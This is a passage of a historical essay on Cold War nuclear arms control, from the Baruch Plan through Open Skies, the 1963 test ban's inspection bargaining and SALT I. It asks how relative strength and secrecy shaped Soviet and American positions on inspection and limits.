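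On 27 October Molotov sent Stalin a four-point proposal for arms reduction that put the ban on atomic weapons first and did not mention inspection. The next day Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Holloway suspects that Skobeltsyn's letter prompted this statement. Molotov presented his four points to the General Assembly on 29 October. He attacked the Baruch Plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly, and warned that the other side might one day have atomic bombs as well.

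Molotov cabled again on 7 November to report that the Americans were criticising the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. He suggested a fifth point calling for permanent control within the Security Council system, with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved it on 9 November. His only comment on it was that inspection of ordinary arms reductions should be separate from atomic inspection, because the first would be temporary and the second permanent.

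The exchange can be read as a real concession. In July Gromyko had rejected Baruch's inspections on grounds of sovereignty, and four months later Stalin privately accepted permanent inspection bodies. The Soviet position also became more specific. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed letting the control organisation make some decisions by majority vote, and during the talks it offered periodic inspections of declared atomic plants. Wu, following Bechhoefer, thinks the United States missed a chance to explore the voting offer and perhaps shift the argument from the veto to the less sensitive question of the inspectors' powers.

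But Skobeltsyn and Molotov both based their arguments on how the Soviet position looked. Neither said that inspectors would make the country safer, and the Soviet bomb programme continued at full speed. The later offers also protected that programme, because the Soviet Union opposed stationing inspectors permanently in any country and its proposals barely addressed searches for undeclared plants. A state could therefore have admitted inspectors to its declared plants and built a bomb elsewhere.

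An honest government that feared attack might also have refused such searches, but the Soviet Union had a bomb programme that a proper search would have threatened. The Soviet change of November 1946 was mostly presentation. Holloway is more cautious, but he notes that a reasoned alternative to the Baruch Plan served Stalin's aim of denying Washington any political gain from the bomb. The alternative had some success on 14 December, when a General Assembly committee unanimously passed a resolution on arms reduction that used most of the wording Molotov wanted.

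### The vote and the deadlock

At the end of December 1946 the Commission approved a report that included Baruch's proposals, with ten members in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the Council never adopted the plan. The vote also showed why Moscow cared so much about the veto, since any control body with a similar membership would have outvoted it just as easily.

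In March 1947 the Security Council asked the Commission for a second report. The majority tried to make inspection more acceptable, and the September 1947 report contained 21 proposals on what inspectors could do, including rules on when they would need a warrant. The Soviet Union still rejected the basic features of the plan, and in May 1948 the Commission reported that it had reached a stalemate.

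The talks also covered production quotas, which would limit each country's atomic production. A draft directive of November 1948 told Soviet delegates to treat quotas as useless without a ban on atomic weapons, according to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. After two years of talks, Moscow still wanted the ban first. It may have been playing for time, since the first Soviet test was less than a year away, or it may have objected to fixing shares of production while the United States kept its bombs.

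### Why the talks failed

Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". If so, no American offer could have succeeded. Gromyko knew Soviet policy from the inside, but he was describing another man's intentions long after the outcome was known. He also said Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, so it remains unclear whether Stalin would have refused a proposal he believed was sincere.

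Others put more of the blame on Baruch. In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, Summerscales (2026) writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report but rejected the Baruch Plan immediately. Oppenheimer thought the failure was predictable because the plan was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". He also faulted Washington for working through the United Nations instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly.

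Baruch certainly made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse. His fight over the veto let Gromyko defend the United Nations Charter rather than Soviet secrecy. But the original Acheson–Lilienthal plan probably would not have fared much better. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and Acheson and Lilienthal had wanted more of it than Baruch did. In its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process, and the Acheson–Lilienthal plan had also left that possibility open.

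Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They cite the problem of sequence, the dangers of inspection, Stalin's commitment to his own bomb, and weak support for the plan in Washington, and they doubt that more competent diplomacy would have made a difference. This is the most convincing account, although the causes are not all independent. For example, distrust made it harder to agree on the sequence, and that argument added to the distrust. Their evidence is also much thinner on the Soviet side, where they rely partly on Gromyko's recollection.

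The lead's effect is clearest in American conduct. Official estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from five to 25 years, and Groves usually said 20. People who expected to stay ahead that long had little reason to accept a risky bargain, and Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required large concessions. Bush had helped write a memorandum in September 1944 warning that others could catch up within four years. If his colleagues had kept that forecast in mind, they might have offered more.

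The effect on Soviet willingness is harder to isolate. The American monopoly made inspection more dangerous for the Soviet Union and the proposed American sequence of steps more lopsided, which gave Stalin reasons to refuse apart from his wish to look firm. But the Soviets feared foreign intrusion before the bomb existed, and the monopoly lasted throughout the main negotiations, so there is no period of equality to compare them with. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome.

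The two sides suspended the talks in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test. The plan was designed to keep every country except the United States from building a bomb, so it was out of date once the Soviet Union had built one.

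## 1950–1963: American superiority, Soviet secrecy and the test ban

The first Soviet test ended the American monopoly but left the United States far ahead. By 1962 it had about eight times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. According to Holloway, it also had 203 land-based intercontinental missiles and 144 missiles on submarines, while the Soviet Union had 36 and 72. American bombers could fly from aircraft carriers and from bases in Europe, Asia and North Africa. The Soviet Union had no carriers and no bases near the United States, so it first built medium-range bombers and missiles that could hit the American bases.

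Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union for most of this period, boasted of Soviet superiority even though the United States was ahead, and he kept foreigners from checking his claims.

### Why a weaker state hides its weakness

Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that if Moscow had admitted inspectors, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The National Security Archive (2003), a Washington research institute, cites the remark in its collection of declassified documents on the test ban.

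In the earlier bargaining example, a leading state that knows its chance of winning a war is 0.8 will accept no less than 70, which leaves its weaker rival at most 30. If secrecy makes the leading state think the odds are even, it will accept as little as 40, and the rival can keep up to 60. Inspection would correct that mistake, so the rival can lose by admitting inspectors even if it never meant to cheat and nobody plans to attack it.

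Secrecy also had a military use. Holloway thinks that in the 1950s the United States could perhaps have destroyed a large part of the Soviet strategic force in a first strike, but only if it knew where the bombers and missiles were.

Khrushchev would not reveal even the number of Soviet missiles, which suggests that he was worried about more than their locations. In 1962 an American diplomat told him that the Soviet Union would keep 70 per cent of its missiles in the first stage of an American disarmament plan. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, in the State Department's published records, Khrushchev replied that the Americans would have to know the total to check a 30 per cent cut. The diplomat answered that inspectors need not see every missile, but this did not persuade him.

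The bluff alarmed Washington but did not make it more generous. In 1955 US Air Force intelligence officers forecast a large Soviet lead in bombers, and people began to speak of a "bomber gap". After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, they feared a "missile gap" as well. Holloway blames these scares on Soviet secrecy and boasting, and also on the American agencies that had an interest in exaggerating the threat.

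Eisenhower, the American president from 1953 to 1961, doubted that the Soviet Union was catching up so fast. He had seen photographs from the U-2, a high-flying spy plane. They covered only part of Soviet territory but showed no rapidly growing missile force. By the summer of 1961, satellite photographs had established that the missile gap favoured the United States.

### Open Skies

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, Eisenhower proposed a plan, known as Open Skies, for the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange military blueprints and let each other photograph their territory from the air. According to *Open Skies*, a study of the proposal and its later revival, he wanted to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament and to lift the secrecy around its forces.

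The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, promised to study the proposal, but Khrushchev rejected it at the buffet a few minutes later. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), the Soviet reaction was "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would do nothing for disarmament and would only let the intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had.

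Khrushchev also called the idea impractical and mainly propaganda, and asked Eisenhower to accept a Soviet inspection plan of 10 May instead. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that Eisenhower told his advisers a week later that he had offered to accept the Soviet plan if Moscow accepted his. The Soviet plan relied on ground posts at sites such as main roads and airfields to watch for preparations for a surprise attack. These posts would have detected a passing army without mapping the rest of the country.

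Aerial photographs would have revealed much more. The Soviet Union had no intercontinental missiles in 1955, but the flights could have counted the bombers on its airfields and ended the bomber scare. They would also have shown American planners where the airfields were. The offer set the same terms for both sides, but the Soviet Union would have revealed more because it was more secretive.

The Soviet Union probably objected to more than the unequal terms. In October 1955 the United States offered to extend the flights to other countries, which would have let Soviet planes photograph the American bases overseas. According to an American chronology in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents, Moscow did not accept this either, and Bulganin declined aerial inspection again the following February.

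Khrushchev's son Sergei wrote in American Heritage's *Day We Shot Down U-2* that the Soviet refusal made Western governments intensely suspicious, because they reasoned that the Soviet Union must be hiding something very dangerous. They made the same kind of mistake about Iraq decades later. The United States photographed the Soviet Union anyway, first with the U-2 and then with satellites, which both sides later accepted as a means of verification.

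### Berlin and Cuba

Khrushchev took some of the greatest risks of the Cold War while the Soviet Union was far behind, which counts against the claim that a lead makes a rival cautious. He had learned to trust nuclear threats during the Suez crisis of November 1956, when he threatened Britain and France with missile attacks unless they withdrew from Egypt. He could not have carried out the threat, but they withdrew, and he concluded that bluffing worked. Most historians give more weight to American opposition and financial pressure in explaining the withdrawal.

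On 27 November 1958 Khrushchev announced that he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany within six months, which would in effect cancel the Western powers' rights in Berlin. The Soviet army could easily have taken West Berlin. Eisenhower replied that no war in Europe would stay non-nuclear, which made that advantage much less useful, and Khrushchev let the deadline pass. He set another in June 1961, hoping the new president, John F. Kennedy, would be easier to pressure, but again he did not sign. In August he decided to build the Berlin Wall to stop people leaving for the West.

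In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to send a force to Cuba, planned at 50,000 troops, with nuclear missiles that could reach the United States. He wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, but Holloway judges from the make-up of the force that Khrushchev cared more about improving the Soviet strategic position. The American lead gave the Soviet Union a reason to take this risk, because missiles in Cuba would partly make up for its shortage of intercontinental ones.

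The Americans discovered the missile sites on 15 October, before the missiles were ready, and a week later Kennedy announced a naval quarantine. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and secretly promised to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

Khrushchev was cautious about war itself. He backed down over Berlin twice, and he was appalled when the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, suggested a pre-emptive nuclear strike if the Americans invaded. But the American lead may have had little to do with this. By the mid-1950s leaders on both sides thought nuclear war unacceptable, and each knew that the other thought so. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in September 1961 that Khrushchev had privately said the two countries were "substantially equal in our ability to damage each other". If Khrushchev believed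 that, he feared nuclear war but did not feel much weaker than the Americans in the way that mattered to him, which also explains why he thought he could win a contest of nerves.

The Cuban settlement is hard to reconcile with the idea that Soviet leaders would do anything to avoid looking intimidated, because Khrushchev retreated publicly and had to keep quiet about the Jupiters. His colleagues did care about how this looked. When they removed him in October 1964, they had prepared an indictment in case he would not resign. In it they complained that the Americans "did not take fright" over Berlin and that the retreat over Cuba had damaged the country's prestige.

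### Telling a test from an earthquake

The test ban is a better case for studying inspection because the two sides eventually bargained over a specific number of visits. Moscow had called for a ban since the mid-1950s, and in March 1958 it announced that it was halting its own tests. Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then agreed to ask scientists whether anyone could police a ban. Their experts met in Geneva that summer.

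A nuclear test in the air is hard to hide because the wind carries its debris abroad. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could detect even a one-kiloton explosion (equal to a thousand tons of TNT) from its fallout within 5 to 20 days, and aircraft could collect samples sooner. An underground test may release no debris, in which case outsiders must rely on seismometers, which record the vibrations it sends through the earth.

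Earthquakes make such vibrations too. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward on all sides, so the first movement at every station should be a push. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the first movement is a push in some directions and a pull in others. But background noise can hide this first movement when the event is small or distant. Analysts can then tell that something shook the ground, but not whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. An inspection team could go to the spot and look for radioactive debris.

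The experts concluded that about 170 control posts could detect tests in the air down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when to send inspectors. The report encouraged Eisenhower to offer a one-year halt to testing. The three powers began negotiating a treaty on 31 October 1958.

American scientists soon cast doubt on the findings. In January 1959 the White House announced that, according to new data from underground tests, many more earthquakes would be indistinguishable from explosions than the experts had thought. The Soviet delegates called this a diversion and refused to discuss it. They were right to doubt the figures, because the air force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

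In theory, a country could also muffle a secret test by setting it off in a huge cavity, so that a 100-kiloton explosion would look like one of half a kiloton. Digging the cavity would have been a large undertaking, since even a 10-kiloton test would need one of about a million cubic metres. But in July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that inspectors would have to visit about 1,715 Soviet events a year to have any real chance of catching small tests, and Eisenhower began to favour a more limited agreement.

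### How many inspections?

The Soviet Union at first wanted a veto over each inspection. In May 1959, Khrushchev suggested that agreeing on a fixed number of inspections per year would make votes, and therefore vetoes, unnecessary. The two sides then negotiated over the number for four years. The table shows their positions as the National Security Archive and the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describe them.

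| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1958 | Inspections of suspicious events, with no fixed number | Inspections only with a Soviet veto |
| May–June 1959 | American officials privately discuss 100 a year | A fixed number, but "no large number" |
| May–July 1960 | 20 a year | 3 a year, without a veto |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 a year | 3 a year, then a veto again, and from November none |
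| August 1962 | Some inspections, number open | None |
| December 1962 to March 1963 | 8 to 10 a year, with private authority to accept 5 | 2 or 3 a year |
| July 1963 | The principle first, numbers later | None |

The Americans proposed 20 inspections a year, enough to cover a fifth of the roughly 100 Soviet events that they expected to be large enough to matter and impossible to identify. Suppose the Soviet Union hid five tests among those 100 events and inspectors chose at random. They would have about a 68 per cent chance of visiting at least one test with 20 inspections, and about 14 per cent with three. Good intelligence would improve both figures. Fewer earthquakes would also improve them, so the American overestimate of earthquakes made the Soviet offer look worse than it was.

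By early 1963 the two sides were close on the number of inspections. Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to settle at five, and Khrushchev had already offered two or three. Brac (1984), in *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties*, gives seven as the final American figure, which is consistent with Washington not disclosing the lowest number it would accept. A misunderstanding made agreement harder. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections in October 1962, and thought his own offer accepted those terms. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and an aide who was there supported him.

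Even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections, they might not have reached a treaty, because they had not agreed on how inspectors would work. In 1961 Moscow had also demanded that three people run the control system instead of one neutral administrator. Khrushchev said the American scheme would put Soviet defence at the mercy of a third party. Gromyko had made a similar objection to majority voting in the Baruch Plan.

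The Soviet offer went from three inspections to none, back to two or three, and then to none again. The United States was well ahead throughout, so its lead may have kept the offer low but cannot explain why it changed.

### The return to testing in 1961

The Soviet Union announced on 31 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so the next day. The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin later said that his country had resumed because the United States was ahead in weapons development and Moscow could not let it keep the advantage. A Soviet diplomat had already complained in September that the United States had tested over a hundred weapons and the Soviet Union only 70. Khrushchev was also under pressure from his own military, and the second Berlin crisis gave him reason to want a show of strength. On 30 October his scientists exploded a 50-megaton bomb.

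Kennedy resumed underground tests in September 1961 and atmospheric ones in April 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

Many American supporters of a ban liked it because it would preserve the American lead. A White House panel advised in 1958 that the United States would be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of that year. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, argued in 1962 that a complete ban would probably favour the United States because it would preserve this lead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing to stay ahead. Moscow could therefore see a threat both in American support for a ban and in American opposition to it.

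Khrushchev's timing suggests that he wanted to narrow the gap before he signed. In 1962 he told an American diplomat that he hoped the results of American experiments would now make a ban possible. The diplomat took him to mean after the next series of Soviet tests. But a trailing state can accept a limit that favours the leader if it fears a third country more. The Soviet Union had also proposed a ban in 1958, when it was behind but wanted to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany and perhaps China. Time's *Russia*, a contemporary report, says Soviet delegates hinted privately that they did not want the Chinese to have the bomb.

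### Were the inspectors really the problem?

Khrushchev usually said he was worried about spies. In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that he would "add not a single one" to the inspections he had offered, and that Western scientists who asked for them were helping to smuggle spies into his country. A few months earlier the KGB had caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had given American and British intelligence important information about Soviet strategic forces. The fear had some basis, since Eisenhower and his advisers had hoped that inspection would put "qualified observers" inside a closed society.

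Soviet officials also proposed a substitute that would reveal less: "black boxes", sealed automatic seismic stations that would record only tremors. In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted that foreigners might help run them. American officials replied that the boxes alone could not distinguish tests from earthquakes, and Kennedy's scientists wanted far more than the two or three the Soviets offered. The proposal is consistent with a government that feared observers more than detection, though a government that planned to cheat might also have offered too few stations to detect its tests.

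The wish to hide weakness explains less of Soviet policy after 1961. American satellites had by then shown how few missiles the Soviet Union had, but Moscow still withdrew its offer of three inspections that autumn. Perhaps Soviet leaders did not know how much the satellites had seen. In any case, a team visiting the site of an earthquake would have seen few missiles. Khrushchev's remark in his memoirs explains his refusal of Open Skies better than it explains this withdrawal.

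American politics kept the number of inspections the United States demanded high. Conservative senators wanted a system that no one could cheat, and the Joint Chiefs could have defeated a treaty by testifying against it. McNamara thought an imperfect ban was safer than none, but he could not promise the Senate that inspectors would catch every small test. The physicist Edward Teller and other scientists from the weapons laboratories kept finding new ways the Soviet Union might cheat. Soviet secrecy was therefore not the only reason for the final gap between three and five inspections.

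### The treaty without inspectors

The Cuban crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to try again. Both mentioned arms control in their last messages of the crisis, and on 19 December 1962 Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts. The crisis did more to encourage compromise than to secure inspections. When talks on the number of inspections failed, Khrushchev withdrew his offer and turned to a treaty that did not require them.

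Since 1959 the West had several times suggested a treaty that would ban nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, where each side could detect them with its own instruments, but not underground. Khrushchev had insisted on banning all tests. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev admired, and on 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept the limited ban because it avoided the inspection issue. He was also motivated by his quarrel with China, which he hoped to isolate.

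The American and British negotiators, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, reached Moscow in mid-July, raised the complete ban again and offered safeguards against spying. Khrushchev compared the offer to a cat's promise to leave the bacon alone. The three governments then agreed on the limited treaty in ten days and signed it on 5 August.

The treaty suited both sides' weapons programmes because it allowed underground testing. The Joint Chiefs made a vigorous programme of underground tests a condition of their support, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. McNamara told the West German chancellor that the treaty would leave the United States with technology "which the Soviets will never be able to obtain". The Soviet Union had accepted a limit while still behind, on terms that let it continue developing weapons without admitting foreign inspectors.

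Some disputes remained despite monitoring from outside. Underground tests by both countries sometimes leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders (National Security Archive, 2013), but the two governments avoided publicly criticizing each other over possible breaches.

France and China refused to sign the 1963 test ban treaty. France had first tested a bomb in February 1960, and China did not test one until October 1964. The treaty would have stopped them from testing in the atmosphere near the start of their programmes, after the leading powers had conducted hundreds of tests. It allowed underground tests, but these cost more. The treaty required no inspections, so France and China cannot have refused for fear of spies. Their refusal is therefore clearer evidence than the Soviet Union's conduct that a state may reject a limit because it is behind.

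Being behind did not by itself make a state refuse, however. Britain was also far behind, but it signed. In 1958 the United States had shared weapon designs with Britain, partly to secure its support for the halt in testing. Kennedy hinted at similar help for France, but President Charles de Gaulle replied that France could not accept conditions on its right to use the weapons, because they were "incompatible with sovereignty". China's leaders saw the treaty as superpower hypocrisy, with some reason, since Washington and Moscow both hoped it would put pressure on China. France went on testing in the air until the mid-1970s and China until 1980. Both signed a complete test ban in 1996, long after building the weapons that the earlier treaty would have made harder to get.

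## 1964–1979: near parity, the SALT talks and the missed limit on multiple warheads

Like France and China, the Soviet Union refused a limit because it was behind. In 1964 it turned down a US proposal, made at a disarmament conference in Geneva, to freeze strategic weapons. The historian Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, attributes the refusal to the gap between the two forces, which a freeze would have made permanent.

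Washington also brought up missile defences that year. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes the memoirs of the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who described a lunch in January with the head of the American arms control agency. The agency head suggested that both countries do without a large anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. The Soviet Union was already building an ABM system around Moscow. The two countries did not begin negotiating on either kind of weapon for almost six years.

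### The Soviet build-up

In those years the Soviet Union built intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) faster than American officials expected. In December 1966 McNamara thought it would have at most about 550 launchers by the middle of 1968, so its force in the mid-1960s was smaller than that. The Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) gives an official estimate of 900 for the actual total in 1968. The later Soviet figures in the table come from Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

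| Date | American ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 203 | 36 |
| Mid-1968, as McNamara forecast in December 1966 | 1,054 | 550 at most |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 900 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | about 1,000 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,500 |

The United States stopped adding ICBMs in 1967. In 1969 it was still well ahead in bombers, with 576, and in submarine-launched missiles, with 656, but the number of Soviet submarine launchers quadrupled during the talks.

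### Did parity bring Moscow to the talks?

In December 1966 the United States proposed talks on freezing both offensive missiles and ABM systems. President Lyndon Johnson repeated the offer in a letter to the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, on 21 January 1967. Kosygin agreed in principle on 27 February but set no date. Johnson pressed him for a date at their summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June, but Kosygin avoided the subject. On 21 June 1968 Kosygin wrote that Moscow was ready to exchange views "more concretely".

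The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 stopped the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) from opening, and the new president, Richard Nixon, then took most of a year to settle his position. The talks began in Helsinki on 17 November 1969.

Kieninger says Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate only once they had reached parity. The dates fit, though Moscow accepted talks slightly before its ICBM force drew level, when it could expect to catch up soon. American analysts predicted it would have between 1,100 and 1,500 ICBM launchers by 1970. A freeze in 1964 would have kept the Soviet Union far behind, but one in 1969 or 1970 would have kept it roughly equal. In May 1969 Dobrynin asked an American diplomat whether the United States would insist on superiority or accept parity, so the question clearly mattered in Moscow.

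Kosygin gave another reason for the delay. He told Johnson at Glassboro that he saw no real prospect of disarmament while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. But American troops were still fighting in Vietnam when he accepted talks a year later.

The American ABM programme is a better rival explanation. In September 1967, three months after Glassboro, the United States decided to build a limited ABM system called Sentinel. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) argues that Moscow had a strong interest in talks because competition in ABMs could speed up the race in ICBMs. The missile gap narrowed and the United States committed to Sentinel in the same period, between Kosygin's evasions and his acceptance, so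 timing alone cannot show which mattered more.

The two causes probably explain different parts of the bargain. A country can want to avoid an expensive race in defences whether or not it has caught up in missiles. It has much less reason to accept a ceiling on missiles while it is far behind, as Moscow was when it refused one in 1964.

Parity also changed what the Americans wanted from a freeze. Johnson had sought one while the United States was far ahead, so American interest in talks did not depend on losing the lead. By the end of the 1960s, Americans feared the Soviet Union would soon outpace them and hoped SALT would slow it down, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009).

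### Verification from outside

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972, together known as SALT I. The ABM Treaty had no end date and allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptor missiles apiece, one to defend the capital and one to defend a field of ICBMs. The Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years.

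Neither agreement provided for on-site inspection. Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), each side agreed to check compliance with its own national technical means, and not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide things from them. Garwin and Sagdeev describe this as the precedent for openly accepting such monitoring and banning interference with it.

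Each country photographed the other's missile fields, shipyards and radars from satellites and compared the count with the agreed limit. Silos and large radars are hard to hide because they take a long time to build and do not move. If something looked wrong, either side could raise it in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that dealt with compliance and ambiguous situations, according to NTI.

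Verification by satellite suited the secretive Soviet government because no foreigner had to enter the country, and the satellites were already overhead. Moscow still made a concession. Khrushchev had refused in 1962 even to say how many missiles he had, and ten years later his successors promised not to hide theirs from American satellites. Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, thought both sides now had enough missiles to retaliate after any attack, so the Soviets had less to fear from being observed. Exposure still had military consequences, because American war plans called for massive attacks on Soviet ABM sites at the start of a nuclear war, both before and after the treaty.

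Near parity made Moscow more willing to compromise on limits but no more willing to let inspectors in. When the Americans asked for on-site inspection in 1970, Moscow again refused.

The method of verification also affected what the two sides could limit. Satellites could be used to count launchers but not the warheads on each missile, and the Interim Agreement limited only launchers. The parity of 1972 balanced a Soviet lead in launchers against an American lead in warheads. Kieninger gives the ICBM ceilings as 1,607 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States, while an official U.S. Defense Department history gives the Soviet figure as 1,618. According to that history, better American technology justified the unequal numbers. Nixon's aide Alexander Haig wrote in a June 1972 letter that the permitted American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet ones about 3,700.

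### From Glassboro to the ABM Treaty

At Glassboro, McNamara tried to persuade Kosygin that missile defences were dangerous. If one country builds a defence, its rival can add enough missiles to overwhelm it, and McNamara had argued in a speech that the extra missiles would cost less than the defence. Both countries would then spend more and be no safer.

Kosygin found this shocking. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, a summary of the discussions, records his complaint that McNamara was taking a "commercial approach". He said offensive weapons were the real cause of tension, and he would consider limits on defences only together with limits on offence. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* says he pounded the table and exclaimed "Defense is moral, offense is immoral!", but the official summary does not include the remark.

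Soviet officials already knew the American case before the Glassboro summit. *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967), prepared for NATO three months before the summit, noted that they had heard it for years at forums such as the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control. They understood it well enough to publish rebuttals.

By 1970 the Soviet position had almost reversed. Soviet leaders now wanted an agreement on ABMs alone, with offensive missiles left until later. They may have come to accept McNamara's reasoning, but they also had more practical motives. In 1967 the Soviet Union was building an ABM system and the United States was not. But the American Safeguard programme, which replaced Sentinel in March 1969, was on paper much more ambitious and capable than the defences around Moscow, so any Soviet lead in missile defence was likely to disappear.

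An ABM race would also have been expensive. Kosygin had told Johnson at Glassboro that he was under great pressure to spend more on civilian needs. Garrity and Mahan point out in *Nixon and Arms Control* that an agreement limited to ABMs would have let the Soviet Union go on modernising its missiles.

China also affected the talks on ABMs. In June 1970, Kissinger reported to Nixon that Moscow had in mind ABMs limited to defence against attack by third countries, according to the U.S. State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside the sentence. A small system around Moscow might stop a few Chinese missiles but could not stop an American attack, so the Soviet Union could keep the most useful part of its defence and give up the rest.

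*The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that the treaty succeeded because it appealed to supporters of disarmament, of stability and of military advantage. This helps explain why Washington and Moscow could sign it without agreeing on its purpose.

### Was Safeguard a bargaining chip?

A bargaining chip is a weapon programme that a government pursues or keeps partly to trade it away. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, argued that Safeguard was a good bargaining chip. They planned up to twelve sites, at first to protect ICBMs and later populated areas, and expected Moscow to limit its missile build-up in return for limits on Safeguard.

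The best evidence for their view comes from the first half of 1971. In December 1970 the Soviet Union formally proposed an ABM agreement first and offensive limits later. Kissinger replied in January, through a private channel to Dobrynin, that the United States would accept an ABM agreement only if it came with a freeze on new ICBMs. Moscow resisted, but on 23 April it agreed that the two sides could discuss offensive limits before completing an ABM agreement. The two governments announced the deal on 20 May.

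The freeze was worth having because the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 ICBMs a year, and at that rate it could have added another 1,000 during the five years of the Interim Agreement. The United States gave up very little in exchange. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), written to explain the agreements, admits that the United States had no intention of building more land-based missiles.

But Safeguard was not needed in 1970 to persuade Moscow to limit ABMs. That April the American delegation proposed restricting them to the defence of national capitals, and the Soviet side quickly agreed. The National Security Archive says that Kissinger apparently expected a refusal, but that Soviet leaders had already decided an ABM race was not in their interest. Nixon and Kissinger then backed away from the proposal and spent the next year or so trying to get Moscow to allow more sites.

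Kieninger's account casts further doubt on the idea that the White House was holding Safeguard to trade it away. In January 1971, two days after Smith suggested a complete ABM ban, Kissinger asked Dobrynin for three American ABM sites. In July the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, sounded out the Americans about a complete ban. Smith wanted to propose one at once, but Nixon stopped him. Kieninger thinks Nixon and Kissinger feared that an ABM ban would destroy the case for multiple warheads, which they wanted more.

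Congress also made Safeguard less valuable as a bargaining chip, because the Soviet Union had little reason to make concessions to end a programme that Congress might end anyway. In August 1969 the Senate came within one vote of prohibiting Safeguard, and Nixon worried throughout the talks that Congress would cut it.

Those who see Safeguard as a bargaining chip can argue that Moscow became interested in limiting ABMs only after the United States had started its own programme, and nothing in the later negotiations disproves this. Safeguard probably also helped Kissinger insist on linking limits on ABMs to limits on offensive missiles. The bargaining-chip argument is weakest as an account of what Nixon and Kissinger intended, since they turned down chances to trade all of Safeguard away.

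### Multiple warheads and the offers of 1970

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and sends each to a different target. The United States began its programme in 1965, partly so that its missiles could overwhelm Soviet ABMs, and made its first test flight on 16 August 1968. The Soviet Union did not test one until 1973.

MIRVs make it more tempting to strike first. An attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each must use at least one missile for every silo it wants to destroy, but a missile with several accurate warheads can destroy several silos. In 1969 the American arms control agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its largest ICBMs, the SS-9s. Four hundred of these would carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every American ICBM.

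A ban was easiest to verify before testing had finished. Satellites and radar could observe test flights, and a military will not rely on a weapon it has not tested. Once a country had tested the system, outsiders could not tell a missile with MIRVs from one without them. According to an American government paper in the National Security Archive, a ban on deployment alone would need highly intrusive random inspections of missile warheads, which Moscow would almost certainly refuse.

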